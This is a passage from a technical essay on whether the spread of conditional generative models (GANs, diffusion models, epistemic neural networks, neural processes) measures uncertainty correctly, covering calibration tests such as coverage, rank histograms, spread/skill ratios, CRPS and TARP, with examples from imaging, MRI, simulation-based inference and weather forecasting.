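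Yang and Perdikaris use a loss that rewards spread. To prevent collapse, it includes the term (1 − λ) · log q(z | x, t, u), where u is the output at position x and time t, and q is the probability that the helper network assigns to the true z given x, t and u. They set λ = 1.5, so the term becomes −0.5 · log q. Minimizing it favours outputs from which the helper network can recover z, and those outputs must vary with z. At λ = 1 the term disappears. The spread on the Burgers equation therefore depends partly on λ, and another value could give a different spread from the same data. The spread also depends on the helper network, since a more accurate one could recover z from smaller variations in u.

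The spread could still help compare one place with another. The loss penalizes variation that violates the equation or the boundary data, so outputs may vary most where these constraints are weakest. If so, a map of the spread would show where errors are likely, though not how large they are.

Retraining gives some idea of what the spread of one network leaves out. Yang and Perdikaris trained the Burgers model 15 times with different random starting weights, and the relative error ranged from 3.2% to 7.9%. They consider this robust, and the runs reached roughly the same solution, but the largest error is about two and a half times the smallest. Changing the balance of training between generator and discriminator had a much bigger effect, with errors from 4% to 150%. Checking whether the spread rose with the error across these runs would test their claim directly, but the tables list only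 errors. The paper also doesn't report coverage, which is how often the truth falls inside the plotted bands of two standard deviations.

Park, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the argument more cautiously in *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer*, which adds a small diffusion model to networks that imitate physics simulators. They too argue that, when the true solution is deterministic, leftover variation points to limited data, approximation error or incomplete training. But they call this a heuristic indication, and they state that the regularity they prove for their model does not guarantee calibrated model uncertainty. The Burgers result seems to warrant the same caution.

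### Training the noise to represent model uncertainty

Training, rather than the form G(x, z), determines what z represents. With a different loss, the same variance formula can measure model uncertainty instead of data noise.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) does this with networks f(x, z), in which z, drawn from a fixed distribution as before, selects one plausible predictor. The paper explains the difference with a drawing that looks like both a rabbit and a duck. A predicted probability of 0.5 for each label may mean that people disagree about the drawing, or that everyone would give the same label and the network has not yet learned which. Joint predictions for two people's labels distinguish the cases. If people disagree at random, each of the four pairs of labels has probability 0.25. If the network lacks data, rabbit–rabbit and duck–duck each have probability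 0.5, and the mixed pairs have probability 0. The network expresses the second case by using the same z for both predictions.

The main difference from an ordinary conditional generator lies in what training asks of each z. A generator's outputs for different z must together reproduce the scatter of the data. In an epistemic neural network, the function selected by each z must fit the data by itself. For regression, Osband and colleagues use a squared loss with a small random shift of each training output:

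[f(xᵢ, z) − yᵢ − σ · cᵢ·z]²

Here σ² is the variance of the data noise, and cᵢ is a random unit vector that stays fixed for training example i. If there are n observations at the same x and we ignore the rest of the method, the best output for a given z is the average of the shifted observations, (average of yᵢ) + σ · (average of cᵢ)·z. If z is standard normal, the variance of this output over z is σ² times the squared length of the average cᵢ, or about σ²/n.

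With σ² = 4 and n = 100, the epistemic network's spread is about 0.04, the squared standard error of the mean of y. A conditional generator trained well on the same 100 observations would have a spread near 4. With 10,000 observations, the generator's spread would stay near 4, while the epistemic network's would fall to 0.0004. To predict the range of a new observation, a user of the epistemic network would have to add the data noise separately.

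Osband and colleagues also add a random network that depends on z and stays fixed during training. The trainable part learns to compensate for this network where there are data. Elsewhere the random network's variation can remain, so the spread does not shrink without evidence. For linear models with normal noise, they prove that the distribution of functions selected by z approaches the exact Bayesian posterior as z gains more components. They have no such proof for deep networks, but their results with image classifiers are encouraging. On ImageNet photographs, one pretrained network with a small add-on gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, and it had fewer parameters in total than two of those networks. An ensemble also fits the form f(x, z) if z is the number of the chosen member, and the variance of the members' mean predictions then estimates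 the second term of the law.

Neural processes use z in a related way, but with one z for the whole function, whereas a conditional variational autoencoder gives each output its own z. *Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) writes an unknown function as F(x) = g(x, z). The model computes a distribution for z from a few known points of the function, then draws z from that distribution to complete the curve. The survey *The Neural Process Family* (2022) accordingly describes the samples as whole functions, and *Neural Bridge Processes* (2025) still interprets z as uncertainty about the function's overall structure.

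To learn how functions vary, a neural process must train on many datasets, each from a different function. Garnelo and colleagues show sampled curves that differ widely away from a single known point, then move closer to each other and to the true curve with 10 and then 100 points. More data reduce this uncertainty, but it covers only the choice among functions like those in training. The weights of g are fixed after training, so the spread over z doesn't include any uncertainty about them.

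So two models can have the same sampling code but different kinds of spread. To interpret the variance, a user has to know how the model was trained and whether each z stands for one output or a whole function.

### Inverse problems depend on the training examples

In an inverse problem, a perfectly trained conditional generator returns the posterior of the unknown y given the measurement x. By Bayes' rule, that posterior depends on the training examples as well as on the measurement:

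p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p_train(y)

The factor p(x | y) describes the measuring process. The factor p_train(y) is the distribution of unknowns in the training set. It is the Bayesian prior on y, separate from the prior on the latent noise. The spread is therefore correct for a case drawn from the same population as the training examples, but may be wrong for any other.

Suppose the unknowns in training are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement adds normal error with variance 1. The posterior then has mean x/2 and variance 0.5. Now suppose the generator is used for someone from a group whose values are centered at 4, again with variance 1, and the measurement is x = 4. The correct posterior for that group has mean 4 and variance 0.5. The generator gives the correct variance but a mean of 2, so an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean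 runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 and excludes 4. If the new group is instead centered at 0 with variance 9, the correct posterior variance is 0.9, and the generator's 0.5 is too small.

The generator has made no training error in either case, and more samples or more examples from the original population would not help. The spread does not reveal the problem either, because the posterior variance in this example is 0.5 for every x. In medical imaging, a generator trained mostly on healthy brains could similarly fill in missing data with healthy tissue and show little variation there. The convergence proof by Ray and colleagues does not rule this out, because it concerns the posterior under the distribution that supplied the training pairs.

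Forward prediction is less exposed to this problem. If the process that turns x into y stays the same, a change in how often each x occurs does not change the distribution of y given x. In an inverse problem, y causes the measurement x, so a change in how often each y occurs also changes the distribution of y given x.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Researchers agree on the arithmetic of the law but disagree about whether the usual names for its terms are accurate. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state, and concludes that the distinction between the terms is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the problem. The fine-scale weather processes mentioned earlier are similar.

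Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In his example, x is 0 or 1, and all the training data come from x = 0, where y is a fair coin flip. At x = 1, y always equals a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictive variance at x = 1 is 0.25, and all of it belongs to the second term, because anyone who knew the bit would know y. More data from x = 0 would never reduce this variance, but a single observation at x = 1 would remove it.

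Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce. This seems a useful correction, and it fits the inverse-problem example, where more examples from the training population would provide no information about the new group but a few from that group would help.

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists several definitions that contradict one another. Suppose a learner has narrowed the probability of an event down to either 0 or 1. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models consider it maximal here, and the second term of the law is also at its largest. Those who define it by the number of plausible models consider it nearly minimal, since only two remain. Researchers also disagree about the error left over when a straight line is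 fitted to curved data. Some call it aleatoric because no amount of data would remove it from a linear model, and others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it.

Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty also tend to be correlated in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of many methods in which the rank correlation between them was 0.8 to 0.999, so both put inputs in nearly the same order. They conclude that an exact split is impossible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that the standard entropy-based terms only estimate how much uncertainty unlimited data would and would not resolve, and that these estimates can be highly inaccurate when data are limited.

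These objections weaken the labels more than the case against relying on one network. A single set of weights cannot measure the second term, whatever it is called. The first term is uncertain too, because plausible networks can differ in their estimates of the data noise as well as the mean. If three networks have output variances of 1, 4 and 7, the average is 4, but someone who trains only one of them will get one of those values without knowing how it compares with the other two.

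## How to test whether the spread has the right size

Held-out cases, pairs of inputs and true outputs not used in training, can help show whether a generator's variance is the right size on familiar inputs. Each input usually comes with only one true output, which is not enough to measure the true variance at that input directly, so the tests pool many cases.

These tests all rely on the fact that, if the predictive distribution is right, the true output behaves like one more sample from the generator. Statisticians call the truth and the samples exchangeable in this case, because swapping them does not change any probability.

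### Coverage at several levels

To measure coverage, you can draw N samples for each test input and sort them. The samples divide the number line into N + 1 gaps, and if the true value is exchangeable with the samples, it is equally likely to fall in any gap. With 99 samples, 90 of the 100 gaps lie between the 5th smallest and the 5th largest, so that interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. With 19 samples, the 90% interval runs from the smallest to the largest. You then compare 90% with the share of test cases whose true value falls inside the interval.

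The measured coverage has a sampling error of √(c(1 − c)/n) for n independent cases and a true coverage of c. At 90% coverage, this is 3 percentage points for 100 cases and 0.6 for 2,500. Errors in neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated, so a thousand pixels from one image give a much less precise estimate than a thousand independent cases.

Coverage needs to be tested at several levels, because a predictive distribution with the wrong shape can have the right coverage at 90% and the wrong coverage at 50% and 99%. Good coverage also doesn't make a prediction informative. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) points out that a method can ignore the measurement, return the Bayesian prior every time, and still have perfect coverage.

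### Rank histograms

A rank histogram shows where the truth falls among the samples. With M samples, the truth's rank runs from 1 (below all samples) to M + 1 (above all samples), and a histogram of the ranks over many cases should be flat. The preprint *GenCast* (2023), on a Google DeepMind weather model, describes the main departures from flatness. A U shape means the truth often lies near or beyond the outermost samples, so the spread is too small. A hump in the middle means the spread is too large, and a peak at one end suggests bias.

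The continuous version is the probability integral transform (PIT), the share of the predictive distribution at or below the true value. Over many cases, the PIT should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

These histograms show whether the spread is too small or too large, which a single score may not show. *TORNADO* (Mifsut Benet, Kassaï Koupaï et al., 2026) compared several generators on a simulated turbulent flow, with 16 samples per case and five network steps per sample. A DDIM diffusion model and a stochastic interpolant (a relative of flow matching that injects noise along the path) had similar calibration errors of 0.095 and 0.106. But the diffusion model's histogram was U-shaped, so it needed more spread, while the interpolant's was humped, so it needed less.

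Bias can make a correct spread look wrong. If a weather model runs too warm at half its locations and too cold at the other half, the pooled histogram is U-shaped even when the variance is right everywhere. Separate histograms for each group of locations would show the two biases.

### Comparing the spread with the error

The next test compares the spread with the error of the predicted mean. For one input, let the truth y have mean m and variance σ². Draw P samples from the same distribution, independently of y, and let ȳ be their average. Then

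average of (y − ȳ)² = average of (y − m)² + average of (ȳ − m)² = σ² + σ²/P = σ² · (P + 1)/P

The cross term vanishes because y and ȳ are independent given the input. The lowest possible expected squared error is σ², which the true mean m achieves. The average of P samples therefore has an expected squared error (P + 1)/P times the minimum.

| Samples averaged, P | Expected squared error ÷ minimum |
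|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.125 |
| 50 | 1.02 |

For an image, the same relation holds at each pixel and so for the total over pixels.

Nobody knows σ² in practice, but the way the error falls as P grows is easy to measure. Suppose the generator's mean is wrong by b and its variance is s². Then

average squared error with P samples = σ² + b² + s²/P

The mean squared error of one sample divided by that of the average of very many samples is 1 + s²/(σ² + b²). This ratio is 2 for a correct generator and 1 for one that has collapsed completely. It is 1.11 for an unbiased generator whose standard deviation is a third of what it should be, and 5 for an unbiased one whose standard deviation is twice what it should be. Bendel and colleagues use the same relation when training their GAN.

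Weather forecasters make this comparison directly. They define the spread as the square root of the average sample variance (with divisor M − 1) and the skill, somewhat confusingly, as the root-mean-square error of the mean of the M forecasts. For exchangeable forecasts the derivation above gives skill = √((M + 1)/M) · spread, so the *GenCast* preprint reports

spread/skill ratio = √((M + 1)/M) · spread / skill

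A ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence. The correction factor is 1.22 for two forecasts, 1.03 for 16 and 1.01 for 50. The variances and squared errors must be averaged over all cases before taking square roots, because averaging the standard deviations gives too low a value.

A ratio of 1 does not guarantee that the predicted variance is correct. A biased generator also has a ratio of 1 if s² happens to equal σ² + b². In the turbulent-flow tests, the stochastic interpolant began with too much spread, and its ratio moved closer to 1 later in the forecast only because its errors grew. Mifsut Benet and colleagues warn against interpreting this as an improvement in its uncertainty estimates. Errors in the reference data also lower the ratio, unless the user adds the variance of those errors to the spread.

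The test is also limited to the mean and variance. In the earlier robot example, the standard normal generator would get a perfect ratio. The PIT would show that its distribution is wrong, because the experts' choices of −1 and +1 would always give values of 0.16 or 0.84.

### Ranking cases by error is not calibration

Many papers report how well the spread correlates with the error, which is a different property from whether the spread has the right size. An invented example shows the difference. Two generators predict means for four equally common kinds of input, and the errors of both are normal with standard deviations of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for the four kinds. Generator A's spread is exactly one third of the error's standard deviation for each kind. Generator B's spread is 8.2 for every kind.

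| Kind of input | Typical error | Spread of A | Coverage of A's 90% interval | Spread of B | Coverage of B's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 42% | 8.2 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 42% | 8.2 | 98% |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 42% | 8.2 | 87% |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 42% | 8.2 | 74% |
| All | 8.2 | 2.7 | 42% | 8.2 | 90% |

Generator A ranks the four kinds perfectly, but its 90% intervals miss the truth more than half the time. It would be useful for choosing which cases to send to an expert, but not for stating a margin of error. Multiplying its spread by 3 would correct the intervals (a later section covers how to find such corrections from held-out data). Generator B has a spread/skill ratio of 1 and almost exactly the right average coverage, but its spread doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones, and no single scaling factor would fix that.

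Lv and colleagues report rank correlations for their variance formula, but these correlations would be the same if every variance were nine times too small.

### Average coverage and coverage for each input

Generator B is marginally calibrated, meaning its coverage is right on average over all inputs. Conditional calibration is stronger because it requires coverage to be right for each input, or at least for each recognizable kind of input.

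Intervals can have the right coverage overall and still miss the truth too often in some groups of cases. Suppose a hospital tests 90% intervals on 1,300 scans, of which 1,000 are easy and 300 are hard. The intervals contain the truth for 990 of the easy scans (99%) and 180 of the hard ones (60%). The total is 1,170 out of 1,300, or exactly 90%. But for a hard scan, there is a 40% chance that the truth lies outside the interval, and doctors probably rely on the interval most for these scans.

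The usual check is to group the test cases by something known in advance, such as season, anatomy or the predicted spread, and measure coverage in each group. Grouping by predicted spread would not help with generator B, whose spread never changes. Small groups make the check imprecise. At 90% coverage, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points with 300 cases but 6.7 with 20. With continuous inputs, the same x rarely occurs twice, so testing coverage at a single input requires including cases with similar inputs.

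### The CRPS and its correction for few samples

The continuous ranked probability score, introduced earlier as a training loss, also serves as a test score. For M samples xᵢ and a truth y, the standard estimate is

CRPS = (1/M) · Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2M²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The double sum includes M pairs that match a sample with itself. Their distance is zero, so the sum underestimates how far apart the samples are. Let D be the average distance between two independent draws from the true distribution. For a perfect generator, the first term averages D and the second averages ½ · D · (M − 1)/M. Subtracting the second from the first gives an average score of (D/2) · (M + 1)/M. The factor (M + 1)/M also appears in the error test, and with two samples it makes the score 50% too high on average.

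The fair CRPS replaces M² with M(M − 1), which gives D/2 on average for any number of samples. Its flaw as a training loss is that if all samples but one equal the truth, the last can take any value without changing the score. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) note this in *AIFS-CRPS* and avoid it by training their weather model on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% standard CRPS. The *GenCast* preprint keeps the standard version for evaluation because its forecasts reuse a limited set of starting conditions and so do not behave like draws from an unlimited supply.

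CRPS is good for comparing two models on the same cases but is a poor test of whether either is calibrated. If the true distribution is standard normal, a correct forecast scores 0.564 on average, and a forecast with the right mean but a spread three times too small scores 0.653, only 16% worse. A calibrated forecast with 16% larger errors would score the same as the narrow one.

Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, therefore split the score into three parts:

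CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the forecasts improves the score, which is 0.089 in the example just given. Uncertainty is the score of a forecast based only on past climate. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score.

### Outputs with many dimensions

Coverage, ranks and CRPS all assess one number at a time. Simulation-based calibration, a version of the rank histogram for inverse problems, does too. One draws an unknown y from the Bayesian prior, simulates its measurement x, samples the generator at x, and finds the rank of each component of y among the samples. Because the test uses only simulated data, it cannot detect whether a particular clinic's patients differ from the training population.

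A generator can pass all these tests and still get the relations between components wrong. If rainfall at two stations always rises and falls together, a generator that matches the rainfall distribution at each station but treats the two as independent still has flat histograms at both. One way to detect this error is to test quantities that combine components. The *GenCast* preprint, for example, also computes CRPS for averages and maxima over circular regions between 120 and 3,828 km in size.

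Lemos and colleagues proposed a more general test in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (2023). It goes by the name TARP, for Tests of Accuracy with Random Points, and works as follows:

1. Take a test pair (x, y) and draw N samples from the generator at x.
2. Pick a random reference point r in the space of outputs.
3. Measure the distance from r to the truth y and to each sample.
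4. Record f, the fraction of samples closer to r than the truth is.
5. Repeat for many pairs and check whether f is uniform between 0 and 1.

The test needs only samples and a distance, so it works for a GAN, whose probability density is not available. According to *Simulation based inference of the ionization history from the 2D 21 cm* (2025), the test's advantage over simulation-based calibration is that it checks all dimensions of the posterior together.

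The choice of reference point r affects which errors the test can detect. Suppose a generator ignores x and returns random training examples. If r is also independent of x, the truth and the samples are exchangeable, so the generator passes. If r depends on x, for example because it is a rough reconstruction from the measurement, the truth will usually be closer to r than the samples are, and the generator fails. This is one reason the method allows the distribution of r to depend on x.

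Results usually appear as a curve of actual coverage against stated level. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) interprets a curve below the diagonal as overconfidence and a curve above it as excessive caution. That rule is reliable for regions centered on the predicted peak but can fail for TARP. In one dimension with r far to one side, f is the PIT. A predicted normal distribution with a third of the right spread then has 33% coverage at the 10% level and 67% at the 90% level, so its curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. A histogram of f avoids this problem because overconfidence gives it a U shape.

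*Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) applies TARP to posterior samplers and reduces each curve to its average distance from the diagonal. This average makes methods easy to rank but does not show the direction of the error.

### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

In simulation-based inference, scientists use a simulator to infer unknown parameters from a measurement. Hermans and colleagues tested seven algorithms on seven problems, which included inferring the parameters of a queue model and the masses of colliding black holes. One of the algorithms trains a normalizing flow on simulated pairs of parameters and measurements, so it is a conditional generator as defined here. They trained with between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations and measured coverage at levels from 5% to 95%.

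Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Small simulation budgets tended to make this worse, but large ones did not guarantee good coverage. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, though not always enough. Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer intervals that are too wide, because wrongly ruling out the true value can misdirect research.

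Testing networks that accept any measurement, as a conditional generator does, took about 200 CPU days on the common problems. Methods that fit one measurement at a time took about 2,800 CPU days, because the whole procedure had to run again for each of 300 measurements.

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes two later remedies. The first, balancing, adds a term to the training loss that favours calibrated or overly wide posteriors. The second uses Bayesian neural networks. With a specially designed distribution over the weights, their coverage was at or above the stated level, or only slightly below it, even with about ten simulations. But they could need orders of magnitude more simulations than ordinary networks to reach the same accuracy, and Delaunoy states that there is no theoretical guarantee against overconfidence.

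When simulations are slow to run, fewer are available for testing too. In a cosmology example, Delaunoy had 2,000 simulations and kept 200 for testing. With 200 test simulations, the sampling error of a 90% coverage estimate is about 2 percentage points, so the test can detect a serious failure but not a mild one.

### Five imaging methods and 1,000 GPU-hours

Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024) ran one of the most thorough coverage tests for images in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?* They slightly blurred photographs of 96 × 96 pixels, added noise, and tried to recover the originals with five methods. They repeated this 2,500 times per method, which took about 1,000 GPU-hours in total.

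Thong and colleagues tested five methods from several decades of work. For each method, they constructed a region that should contain the true image with a stated probability and counted how often it did. The first two methods are a hierarchical model with a simple Gaussian description of images and a total-variation model, which favours images made of flat patches. The convex ridge regularizer (CRR) learns a small set of filters from data, PnP-ULA builds a denoising network into a Langevin sampler, and DDRM is a diffusion method with 280 million parameters.

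| Method | Coverage at 80% | At 90% | At 95% | At 99% | Accuracy (PSNR, dB) | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1 | 0.6 |
| Total variation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.7 | 1.0 |
| CRR | 91.2% | 91.7% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 32.0 | 5.3 |
| PnP-ULA | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 33.0 | 5.1 |
| DDRM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 43.0 | 13.5 |

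DDRM's PSNR, a logarithmic measure of reconstruction accuracy, was 13 dB higher than the hierarchical model's, which corresponds to a squared error about 20 times smaller. Yet DDRM's regions almost never contained the true image. Thong and colleagues conclude that existing Bayesian imaging methods generally do not give reliable probabilities, and that accurate or realistic images are no evidence that they do.

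The results for CRR and PnP-ULA show why testing one level is not enough. Their coverage is almost perfect at 90%, but it hardly changes as the stated level goes from 80% to 99%, so their regions are too wide at 80% and too narrow at 99%. A likely explanation is that the regions are much too wide for about nine images in ten and much too narrow for the rest, which would be a failure of conditional calibration. Thong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures only average coverage.

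DDRM's coverage figures of zero do not show how much too small its spread is, and the spread need not be close to zero. Its region is a ball around the average of 100 samples, just large enough to hold the stated share of them. A colour image of this size has 27,648 values, and in that many dimensions nearly all samples lie at almost the same distance from their average. If the values were independent, a spread only 5% too small would leave practically every true image outside the ball. Real pixels are correlated, so the actual shortfall may well be larger.

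The (P + 1)/P relation also biases this test against DDRM. The truth's squared distance from the average of 100 samples is 1.01 times the variance, but each sample's own squared distance is only 0.99 times the variance, because that sample is part of the average. A rough worst-case calculation, which is not from the study, treats the 27,648 values as independent and gives even a perfect sampler coverage of only about 14% at the 90% level and 50% at the 99% level. DDRM's 0.9% coverage at the 99% level is still strong evidence of overconfidence, but the test itself may account for part of the gap at lower levels.

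The study covers one mild deblurring task, though Thong and colleagues say the results agree with earlier comparisons on tomography and other problems. None of the five methods trains on pairs of images and measurements, as a conditional GAN does, so the findings apply less directly to such models. *Bayesian Imaging with Data-Driven Priors Encoded by Neural Networks* (Holden, Pereyra and Zygalakis, 2021) is an encouraging exception. It found very accurate probabilities with a variational autoencoder as the model of possible images, but only on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits.

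### Why weather models do better

GenCast, also a diffusion model, has a spread close to the right size. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on reconstructions of the weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019 with 50 forecasts per case. Its spread/skill ratios were typically just under 1 and its rank histograms tended to be flat, much like those of ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast's CRPS was significantly better than ENS's on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

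Price and colleagues also trained a deterministic model with the same architecture and perturbed its starting weather to produce varied forecasts. These forecasts were consistently overconfident, with ratios well below 1 and U-shaped histograms. GenCast's calibration therefore seems to come from learning the whole distribution, not just from a large network and plenty of data.

AIFS-CRPS, an ECMWF model, gave more mixed results. For the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pattern of tropical winds and rain, its spread matched its error closely at all forecast lengths up to several weeks. Outside the tropics, the spread was larger than the error for a range of variables, most visibly the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, and the match was worse than for the physics-based ensemble. Lang and colleagues think the likely cause is the starting conditions, which they took from the physics-based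 system. That system adds extra perturbations to make its spread large enough. AIFS-CRPS has smaller errors and probably does not need the extra perturbations, and in early tests, changing the perturbation size improved the match.

This episode illustrates an advantage weather forecasting has over imaging. The true weather becomes known within days of every forecast, at every point on the globe, so developers can detect and correct a spread that is too large. The true image behind a patient's scan may never become available. Forecasters also have decades of records from the same atmosphere, and forward prediction is less sensitive than an inverse problem to changes in the mix of cases.

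Plentiful data are not enough, though. Particle physicists can simulate as many true outputs as their computers allow, yet Diefenbacher and colleagues still count well-calibrated uncertainty among the hard questions for generative models in physics. Even in weather forecasting, the truth is sometimes uncertain. Price and colleagues compare GenCast with a reconstruction of the weather, not with direct observations, and note that this comparison does not reward a model for representing uncertainty about the starting conditions. Rain gauges are so sparse in much of Africa that Nath and colleagues scored every model against three rainfall datasets.

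A model that is well calibrated at one forecast length may not be at another. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2026) tests two adaptations of GenCast on seasonal forecasts, using reliability diagrams. A reliability diagram groups forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the event occurred in each group. If the forecasts are well calibrated, events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. One version was about as reliable as SEAS5, an established seasonal forecasting system, but the other had little more skill than a forecast based only on past climate.

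## Why some generators give too little spread

Calibration tests can show that a generator's spread is too small, but not why. The cause is often the training loss, which may be lowest when the generator ignores its latent noise.

### One output for each input

A conditional GAN usually trains on only one output y for each input x. An MRI training set, for example, has one true image per measurement, although many images might fit that measurement. If the generator returns that image for every value of its random input z, the discriminator can't distinguish its outputs from the real image. Bendel and colleagues conclude that the usual adversarial loss gives the generator no incentive to vary its output for a fixed x, so it can learn to ignore z.

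With unlimited data, adversarial training should not produce too little spread, because the adversarial loss is lowest when the generator's distribution matches the true one for every input. With a few thousand images, though, probably no two measurements are similar enough for the discriminator to learn how much their true images differ.

Remedies for low spread in ordinary GANs do not carry over well to conditional GANs. One remedy shows the discriminator a batch of real or generated images so that it can detect when the generated ones are too alike, but there is no batch of real images for a single measurement. The problem is milder when the input is a class label such as "dog", because each label has many examples.

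Adler and Öktem (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Inversion*, still use pairs. They give the discriminator two images for each measurement, either one real and one generated, in random order, or both generated. If the generator has collapsed, the two images in a generated pair are identical, which makes the pair easy to recognize. The first image of a mixed pair is equally likely to be real or generated, so its distribution can equal the generator's only if the generator's equals the true one. The correct generator therefore remains the optimum.

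Adler and Öktem tested the two-image discriminator on CT scans at 2% of the normal X-ray dose, training on nine patients and evaluating on a tenth. With an ordinary discriminator, the samples hardly varied and their average was still noisy. With the two-image discriminator, the standard deviation map from 1,000 samples agreed well with that of a separate network trained to predict the squared error directly. They acknowledge that sampling and direct prediction could share the same bias.

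### Squared error favours zero spread

GAN training is unstable, so developers often add a reconstruction loss that pulls outputs toward the true one. Lee, Ha and Kim argue in *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation* that this loss makes mode collapse worse. They note that several earlier image-translation models ignored their noise input, and that some developers had removed it.

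Ohayon and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by applying the squared error to an average of P samples instead of to each sample. Bendel and colleagues show that this still favours collapse. Their loss has the same form as the earlier error test. With σ² for the true variance, b for the error of the generator's mean, s² for the generator's variance and ȳ for the sample average,

average of (y − ȳ)² = b² + s²/P + σ²

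Training cannot change σ², so the loss is lowest when b = 0 and s = 0. With σ² = 4 and P = 8, a perfect generator scores 4.5, and one that always returns the correct mean scores 4. A larger P reduces the penalty on spread but does not remove it.

An obvious fix is to subtract s²/P from the loss, using the unbiased variance estimate. This leaves b² + σ², which does not depend on s. Subtracting slightly less makes the spread collapse again, and subtracting slightly more makes the loss fall without limit as s grows, so no weight on the variance makes the correct spread the optimum.

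### An absolute error with a reward for spread

Bendel and colleagues instead use the absolute error of the sample average and subtract a reward proportional to the samples' standard deviation. If the truth and the outputs are normal and the generator's mean is correct, then y − ȳ is normal with variance σ² + s²/P. The average absolute value of a centered normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

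loss = √(2/π) · √(σ² + s²/P) − β · s

where β is the weight of the reward. The first term is flat near s = 0 and steepens as s grows, while the reward rises at a constant rate. They balance where

β = √(2/π) · (s/P) / √(σ² + s²/P)

Setting s = σ gives β = √(2/(πP(P + 1))), or 0.326 for P = 2. This weight does not depend on σ, so the same β works for pixels with little or a lot of variation.

For σ = 2 and P = 2, the two losses compare as follows.

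| Generator's spread s | Squared error | Absolute error with reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.37 |
| 2 (correct) | 6.0 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 1.46 |

Bendel and colleagues prove that this loss recovers the true mean and covariance if the network can produce any mean and covariance, and if the pixels of both the true and the generated images are independent and normally distributed given the measurement. Real images do not meet the second condition because their neighbouring pixels are correlated, whereas the loss treats each pixel separately.

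The normal assumption can matter a lot when a feature is rare. Suppose a pixel is 1 in 10% of the images that fit a measurement and 0 in the rest. With P = 2 and β = 0.326, a generator that reproduces this split has a loss of 0.128, while one that always returns 0 has a loss of 0.100, so the loss favours leaving the feature out. Multiplying β by 1.73 would make 10% the best frequency, but the loss for a normally distributed pixel would then keep falling as its spread grew. These figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from the paper, and they leave out the adversarial loss, which should partly counteract both errors.

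Bendel and colleagues therefore adjust β during training. After each pass through the training data, they measure the squared error of single samples and of eight-sample averages on validation images. The first should be 16/9 (about 1.78) times the second, according to the (P + 1)/P relation. They increase β if the measured ratio is lower than this and decrease it if the ratio is higher.

This tuning ties the spread to data the generator has not trained on, but only through one number for the whole validation set, so too much spread in some images can offset too little in others. As with the spread/skill ratio, bias has the same effect as data noise, so the tuning adds spread to cover it. The added spread may be useful for error bars, but the total spread no longer estimates the data noise alone.

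### What averaging shows in an MRI test

Bendel and colleagues compared the three approaches on brain images from the fastMRI dataset. They used 12,200 images for training and a quarter of the usual scanner data. The GANs had the same architecture, except for the extra discriminator input that Adler and Öktem's method needs. Accuracy is measured in PSNR, where higher is better.

| Training method | Spread | PSNR of one sample | PSNR of 32-sample average | Gain |
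|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on sample average | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 39.44 dB | 39.47 dB | 0.03 dB |
| Two-image discriminator | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 35.63 dB | 37.82 dB | 2.19 dB |
| Absolute error with tuned reward | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 36.96 dB | 39.55 dB | 2.59 dB |

Averaging doesn't improve a collapsed generator's accuracy, because its images are identical. Averaging samples from the true posterior would improve accuracy by 2.88 dB. By the formula above, a gain of 0.03 dB means the spread is less than about a tenth of the typical error of the mean, and the 2.59 dB gain suggests a spread about 7% too small. These estimates are rough because the published accuracies are averages in decibels.

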